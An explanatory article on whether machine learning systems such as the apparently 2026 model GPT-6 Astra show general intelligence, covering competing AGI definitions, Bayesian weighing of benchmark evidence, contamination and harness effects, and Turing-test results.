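# Evidence for and against general intelligence in machine learning systems

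## The disagreement and how evidence can bear on it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can perform well, or learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks. People usually measure such a system against human ability, but they disagree about which abilities count, how well the system must perform, and what test would show that it does. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once belonged to a small community of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when most of their field thought the goal absurd. Companies have since adopted AGI as a goal, and some executives now believe they have reached it.

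On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had supplied the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained the model and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

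The AGI Society, a scholarly association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web does credit Brockman with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase comes with no test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans the phrase refers to, what the system is smarter at, and with what tools. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Johnson objects that this makes general intelligence depend on what labour markets happen to reward.

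At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. The criterion that time was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman had proposed this criterion, Fortune (2026) reported, and Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention it.

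Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the models were astounding but fell well short of the versatility of a well-educated adult. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, thinks AGI arrived years ago. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

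### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

Astra is a large language model. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In training, a computer shows the network passages of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After many repetitions, the developers usually train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that next-word prediction is a special sort of narrow task, because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In this view, training on a narrow task can produce a general ability. Much of the disagreement is about how far it has done so.

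Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. People who call the model general and people who deny that it is can each cite one of these scores as a starting point.

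A model takes these tests inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in the test-makers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A harness can also make a model perform worse. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that some instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written for earlier models now have this effect on Astra. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a claim about "Astra" is incomplete unless the harness is specified.

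AGI also differs from superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all areas. Musser separates two dimensions, breadth and level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but not very good. AGI in the usual sense needs breadth at roughly the human level, and superintelligence needs it at a far higher level. People often confuse the two in ordinary use, which affects what they demand as proof of AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the ten tasks Marcus has set as a test of AGI look more like tests of superintelligence.

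### Disputes about words, facts and mechanisms

People who argue over whether AGI has arrived may disagree about three different things, and often about more than one of them at once.

Some of the dispute is verbal, in that the parties expect the same behaviour from the same systems but describe it differently. Somebody who rejects the 2023 claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig may agree with them about what the models of 2023 could do and only want to reserve "AGI" for something more capable. One way to check whether a disagreement is verbal is to ask each person to predict, without using "AGI" or "intelligence", which tasks Astra will manage over the next year. If their predictions match, no experiment on Astra will settle the disagreement, because they already expect the same results. They have to choose a definition, and the choice can matter. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached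 contractual consequences to the arrival of AGI, so for a time a good deal of money depended on what the term meant.

A factual dispute is one in which the parties expect different things to happen. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Researchers can check this prediction by giving the model tasks that most eight-year-olds manage. The results can settle the dispute, at least if the parties have agreed on the tasks and the harness. If Astra failed a few of them, Brockman could accept the result and still hold that the system is "generally" smarter than people. The remaining disagreement would be about what "generally" means.

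In other disputes, the parties agree about what the system does but disagree about the mechanism that produces it. When the interviewer at Stratechery suggested that real AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad of written notes is a detail. He cared about whether the system adapts to its user. Someone else could agree that the system adapts but argue that it is only retrieving notes and has learned nothing.

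Watching more of the same behaviour will not help settle a disagreement about the mechanism behind it. But two accounts of a mechanism usually predict different results in some situation, and researchers can test that situation. For example, if they delete a system's notes, an ability that depended on the notes should disappear, while one held in the weights should survive. Researchers can also examine the inside of the network. If two accounts agree about every possible behaviour and every internal measurement, no observation can distinguish them.

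OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. We would expect that score from a model with real skill at the task, but also from one that had seen many of those flaws in its training data. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, against 5.5% for OpenAI's previous model. The drop from 100% is some evidence that the perfect score overstated Astra's skill, although the recent flaws may simply be harder to exploit. Astra's large lead over the previous model suggests that memorization does not explain the whole result.

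### How much an observation should move an opinion

The rule for weighing such results is Bayes' theorem, which has a convenient form when there are two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, and an observation E:

P(H1 given E) / P(H2 given E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E given H1) / P(E given H2)]

The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, how much more probable H1 is than H2 after the observation. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before the observation. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable the observation is under H1 than under H2. New evidence changes the odds only through this ratio.

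Suppose H1 is that a certain system can learn most office jobs about as fast as a new employee, and H2 is that it does well only at work resembling its training data. Assume these are the only two possibilities and are equally likely at the start. Let E be the event that, within a year, the system takes on an unfamiliar job and holds it for three months without help. People who believe H1 give E a 50% chance, and people who believe H2 give it 5%.

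| What happens | Chance under H1 | Chance under H2 | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards (H1 to H2) | Probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system holds the job | 50% | 5% | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The system does not hold the job | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | about 1 to 1.9 | 34% |
| Some other event that both sides gave 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

People often overlook the last row. If both sides thought an event equally likely, it doesn't change the odds, however impressive, expensive or widely reported it is. Success shifts the odds towards H1 more than failure shifts them towards H2, because the event was very unlikely under H2. The final probability also depends on the starting odds. After a success, someone who began at 99 to 1 against H1 would move by the same factor of ten and give H1 a probability of about 9%.

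The same calculation applies to Huang's announcement. His company sells the chips and owns part of the customer, so he has reasons to say that AGI has arrived whether or not it has, and by Roytburg's count he had already said so twice. The likelihood ratio of the statement is therefore close to one. The announcement adds very little to whatever evidence there was before it, though the claim could still be true.

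Share prices are also weak evidence. On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia fell 2% and CoreWeave, a computing supplier with close ties to OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things at once, and that real AGI could even lower Nvidia's price by raising interest rates. He prefers to watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, they should rise about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect, so expected growth of 10% would put real rates near 10%. In work that he cited, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of over 0.1 percentage points when major models came out. That counts against the idea that investors expected explosive growth. It is much less relevant to whether a model is general, since a system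 could meet many definitions of AGI and still take decades to change the growth rate.

The formula also requires a definition of AGI. Until somebody says what AGI would do, the claim "AGI has arrived" gives no probability to any particular event, so the ratio can't be calculated.

People can draw different conclusions from the same result even when the hypotheses are clear. For example, three people might start at even odds on whether a model has general ability, then see it get a near-perfect score on a set of games meant to be new to it. An optimist thinks this score had a 50% chance if the model has general ability and 5% if it does not, and so moves to 91%. A sceptic agrees about the 50% but thinks that a developer with enough practice on similar games could reach the score without general ability 40% of the time. The ratio is then 1.25, and the sceptic ends at 56%. The third person suspects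 that the games leaked, might put the chances at 20% and 40%, and would end at 33%, less convinced than before. Their arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about how often a system without general ability would produce that score. Researchers can investigate this by searching the training data for the games, changing the harness or writing new games.

Good scores on several tests cannot always be counted as separate evidence. Two results with likelihood ratios of ten each multiply the odds by a hundred only if, once the first is known, the second is still ten times more probable under H1 than under the alternative. If a model that passes one mathematics test nearly always passes the next, whichever hypothesis is true, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

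### The evidence on offer

Proposals for testing machine intelligence go back at least to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and the AGI Society has assessed Astra against a long list of them. People now cite more varied evidence. Some researchers turn a definition of intelligence into a set of measurements, which at least gives the hypotheses some content. Others reword test questions, keep tests secret or look inside the network to learn how easily a system could score well by recall. Statistical studies of many scores examine whether one general ability or a collection of separate skills lies behind them, which affects how much new evidence each additional score provides. Researchers also use unfamiliar games to try to measure learning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible.

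Scaling curves show how a model's errors shrink as developers add computation and data. They bear on AGI researcher Joscha Bach's complaint to Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire Internet. New mathematical and scientific results are useful evidence because the answers could not have been in the training data, but it is important to check which system produced them. Days after the launch, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to the company, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and verify it. Paid work comes closest to the definition in OpenAI's charter, and physical tasks test abilities that work on a computer does not. In bets and pre-agreed tests, the parties settle what would count as evidence before they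 see the result, so neither can adjust the likelihoods afterwards.

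## Definitions of general intelligence and the measurement each one calls for

Whether Astra is an AGI depends partly on the definition used and the measurement it calls for. One definition calls for a score on every problem that a computer could pose, and another for a record of how much practice the system needed. Others call for comparing the system with a sample of adults or measuring how much of the economy's work it does better than people. Each of these measurements has different problems.

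### Success in all computable environments

The broadest definition covers success in every environment a computer could simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) first define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this after some rounds and changes its guess.

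The formal definition adds up the agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that we would expect the agent to collect in that environment.
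- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

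An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The learner plays chess very poorly but gets a little reward in almost every environment.

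They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting simple environments more heavily gives higher scores to agents that prefer the simpler hypothesis.

The weights also answer an objection based on the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, any two algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems if every problem has the same weight. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever the first two are. Every guessing rule is then right half the time, so no rule is more intelligent than another.

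Now suppose the shortest description of 000 takes 2 bits and that of 001 takes 4 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so after 00 the next digit is 0 with probability 4/5, and guessing that the pattern will continue is the better choice. Legg and Hutter answer the objection by noting that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they do not use. They could not have used equal weights anyway, because there are infinitely many environments.

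This reply is correct, but the question then becomes whether the weights should be based on simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who wants to know whether a system could run a hospital has little reason to think that the environments with the shortest programs matter most.

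The measurement is impractical because researchers usually cannot determine K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To show that a program is the shortest, they would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of these never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a given program will stop. A researcher who finds a short description knows that K is at most that long, but usually cannot prove that nothing shorter exists.

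K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight a thousandfold, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in the C-Test, where people continue sequences of letters but don't interact with an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described the step from the definition to a practical test as "not straightforward".

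### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but can do much less. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, firmly favors learning as the measure and calls skill merely the output of intelligence. If developers know the task in advance, they can reach any level of skill by building the solution into the system or supplying unlimited training data, but the system may then be useless at the next task.

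Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × expected [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much we care about the task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started to practise. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice, so repetitions that a fast learner no longer needs do not count against it. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and captures how far the solution that works in the test differs from the simplest one that would have worked in practice. If the same program does for both, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

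For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with difficulty 0.5, so an ordinary benchmark would score them equally. Skill and value are both 1, and each system has priors of 0.1. The first system needed experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needed experience of 1.9, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25.

The full formula relies on the same kind of complexity measure as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly. For a language model, it is also unclear when practice begins. The training text counts as experience if practice begins with random weights, but as part of the priors if it begins with the finished model. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so a score achieved through training data adds little to measured intelligence either way. But nobody knows how much of the trillions of words in the training data is relevant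 to a particular task.

Chollet's practical solution is to use tasks that require only knowledge people have from birth or soon after, such as a basic sense of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. This idea led to the ARC puzzles.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Chollet does not claim that it does, and offers his definition as a useful guide for research. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that models with higher scores on ARC, the test based on this definition, are not necessarily the ones people prefer to use.

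### Whether any intelligence is general

The no-free-lunch theorem raises the question of whether human intelligence is general. Chollet argues that it is general only in the sense that a fit person's body is. A body that evolved for running on the savanna can also swim across a lake or climb Mount Everest, but it would not survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and only makes sense relative to a range of tasks. For AI, he recommends using the tasks that matter to people.

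Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in a December 2025 interview and said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, people seem general to themselves only because they cannot conceive of the problems that are beyond them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he argued that the human brain and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

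LeCun responded with a counting argument about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible ways to sort those signals into two groups. If a few quadrillion bits are enough to describe a brain's wiring, then brains can perform at most 2^(a few quadrillion) of these sorting tasks, a vanishingly small share of the total.

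Hassabis and LeCun can both be right, because Hassabis was talking about what a system could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what a brain of fixed size can do. LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". No finite test could confirm Hassabis's claim about what is possible in principle, and the counting argument applies equally to every brain and computer, so we can't learn much about Astra in particular from either.

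In 2026 LeCun and several co-authors proposed a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. Researchers testing for it would have to measure learning, much as Chollet proposes.

### Comparison with human performance

Most people who talk about AGI have human-level ability in mind. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by performance, which has five levels above "no AI".

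| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
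| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Morris and colleagues rate a system as general at a given performance level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks and can learn new skills. Physical ability adds to a system's generality, but neither it nor real-world deployment is required. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it wrote short essays competently but was unreliable in mathematics and on facts. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people have meant by the term AGI.

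Applying the percentiles requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately did not supply. They did not set a pass mark either. In one passage they suggest that a system earns its level by passing the majority of a future benchmark. In another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. A system that passed 80% of the tasks would qualify under the first statement, might not under the second, and would fail under the third.

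*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the DeepMind scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

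DeepMind published a more detailed plan for measurement in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

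The plan calls for private test tasks, which an independent third party should audit. A large sample of people, representative of all adults with at least a secondary education, would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools as the system. The researchers would then work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The 2023 definition instead used skilled adults for comparison. On a question about contract law, for instance, a cross-section of high-school graduates is much easier to beat than a group of lawyers.

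Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting all ten results as a profile, with no overall total. In their view, a system that trails people on even one faculty would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence. Most individuals would also fail this standard if they were compared with the median person. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still be below the median on at least one faculty.

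The plan has acknowledged gaps. The profiles it presents are of imaginary systems, and it identifies few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. It calls for testing a system together with its tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the Internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures only its ability to search.

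Legg co-wrote the 2007 formula and both DeepMind frameworks. His standard for measuring intelligence has changed from performance across all computable environments to performance compared with that of adults who finished secondary school.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

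| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

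GPT-5 scored zero, its lowest result, on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A typical question would be, "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" GPT-4 scored zero on this too, and on reasoning, vision and hearing.

The result depends heavily on the decision to add the scores together. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. If memory storage were a requirement, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both fail, despite the 30 points between their totals.

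We could also take the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together (each as a fraction of full marks) and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. If GPT-5 earned 1 of the 10 points for memory storage instead of none, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 49%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. How large the same improvement looks depends on the formula, and the theory of human abilities does not determine which formula to use for a machine.

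Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, which they define as expected performance over a range of tasks. Two models can have the same average when one fails on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest, so Dhar and colleagues add a second number for how tightly a model's successes cluster on a scale of difficulty. This number can also mislead, because a model that solves everything up to a high difficulty has more widely spread successes than one that solves only the easiest tasks, and their formula therefore rates the weaker model as more general.

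The scores also depend on who grades the answers, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand and publish an estimate. They do not report how a sample of well-educated adults would score, and they say that 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score dates from October 2025, eleven months before Astra's release, so it does not describe Astra.

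Another dispute is over what should count as memory. Developers often make up for a model's missing storage by giving it a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, or a tool for looking things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. OpenAI's Greg Brockman considers it a detail whether memories sit in a model's weights or in its notes. The same behaviour could therefore be scored differently under these two positions.

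### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ..." To measure this, researchers would list the kinds of work that people pay for, test whether the system does each one better than people without much supervision, and add up the shares of work where it does. They would first have to decide how to measure "most", for example by working hours or by wages. Suppose a system outperforms people at all desk work but no other work, and desk work makes up 45% of working hours but 60% of wages. The system would meet the definition if researchers counted wages but not if they counted hours.

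The total also changes as machines improve. When software makes a service very cheap, that service accounts for a smaller share of the economy, and work that machines do badly accounts for a larger share. A system's success could therefore lower its score on this measure, unless the researchers fix the list and the prices in advance.

Morris and colleagues like that the definition in OpenAI's charter concerns what a system can do and offers a possible way to measure it. They object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. The definition also seems to require that the system be deployed, which law or custom could prevent even if the system could do the work. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics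 division in 2021.

A simpler test is financial. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure, but a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

### One system under every definition

A hypothetical system can prove research-level theorems and do other desk tasks about as well as a typical skilled adult, as long as each task fits into one session. It can learn new methods during a session but forgets everything afterwards. It is clumsy with physical objects.

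| Definition | What matters most for this system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | success over all environments, including those that take longer than one session | a score far above Deep Blue's, with no pass mark |
| Chollet | how much practice and prior knowledge it needs for each new skill | unknown until someone measures its learning |
| LeCun and co-authors | whether it can learn to outdo people at important tasks | not general, but neither are people |
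| Morris and colleagues | whether learning that lasts one session counts as learning a skill | "Competent AGI" if it does, "Emerging AGI" if not |
| Burnell and colleagues | memory below the human median | short of human generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | zero for memory storage | at most 90%, so not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | the share of paid work that needs hands or lasting memory | probably not AGI, unless desk work in short sessions is most of the total |

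The system's mathematical talent counts for little under any definition in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues cap mathematics at 10% of the total score, however good the system's proofs are. Chollet would discount the talent if it came from training on a huge number of worked problems. Under the charter's definition, the talent counts only toward paid work that uses mathematics.

The system's clumsiness does not count against it under the definition from Morris and colleagues, which does not require physical skill, or the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves physical skill out. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under the generation of outputs, so clumsiness could lower the system's score there. Clumsiness matters most under the charter's definition, if "work" includes building houses and caring for patients.

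If an engineer gives the system a file in which it can write notes and read them in later sessions, several of the verdicts in the table could change, even though the network's weights stay the same. Burnell and colleagues test the system together with its tools, so its memory could rise above the human median. Morris and colleagues would have more reason to say that it learns new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues might have to award marks for questions about yesterday's conversation, although they regard this kind of help as covering up a missing ability. Under the charter, the notes matter only if they are good enough for the system to do better work than people.

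## Whether good performance is enough: altered questions, hidden tests and internal mechanisms

Most definitions of general intelligence are based on a system's results. Legg and Hutter add up its rewards, and Hendrycks and colleagues grade its answers. A system that remembers an answer gets the same credit as one that works it out, unless the test makes remembering useless. Researchers disagree about how much of language models' success comes from memory and shallow tricks, and about whether this matters.

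### The argument from behaviour

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that AI already has general intelligence (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026). They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and they assume that people have it. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads or relying on any single test. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

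Chen and colleagues present evidence at three increasingly demanding levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best language models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels. They do not require the third, because we don't require it of people, though AI systems have since produced mathematical proofs that are relevant to it. General intelligence would be the obvious explanation for a person with the same record, and they think it is the best explanation for the models too.

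Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. They respond to the objection that language models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, and the objection that models wait to be asked something by noting that the Oracle of Delphi did too. Critics also say that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, which researchers can test by changing the circumstances.

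Some philosophers were unconvinced. In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, the lookup table, which is a stored list that pairs every possible input with a suitable output. A large enough table could handle any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also denied that it is biased to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, when we judge a person by their answers, we already know that they have a human brain and aren't looking the answers up on a phone.

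An example with invented numbers shows why this background knowledge matters. Suppose that any person or model that understands the law has an 80% chance of passing a bar exam. A person who doesn't understand it might pass 1% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80. A model that has read thousands of similar questions might pass 40% of the time without understanding the law, which lowers the ratio to 2. Maudlin is therefore right that the same result can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. The lookup table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues only claim that intelligence is the best explanation. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can give good answers, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

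### What the Turing test measured

Evidence for the first level includes a Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at San Diego, first reported in March 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, and both tried to pass as human. After five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, and each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators guessing at random would mistake the program for the person half the time.

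| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | detailed persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | detailed persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% |

The minimal instructions gave the model some background information and told it that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. They argue that the models' dependence on this prompt does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model.

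That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass as human. The table still gives two reasons to doubt that the test measures general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, yet the persona doubled its success. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which fills in sentence templates, although GPT-4o can do far more. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they were often right when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Jones and Bergen add that surface tricks cannot explain everything, since a model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with.

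Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so every game in a second experiment lasted fifteen. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

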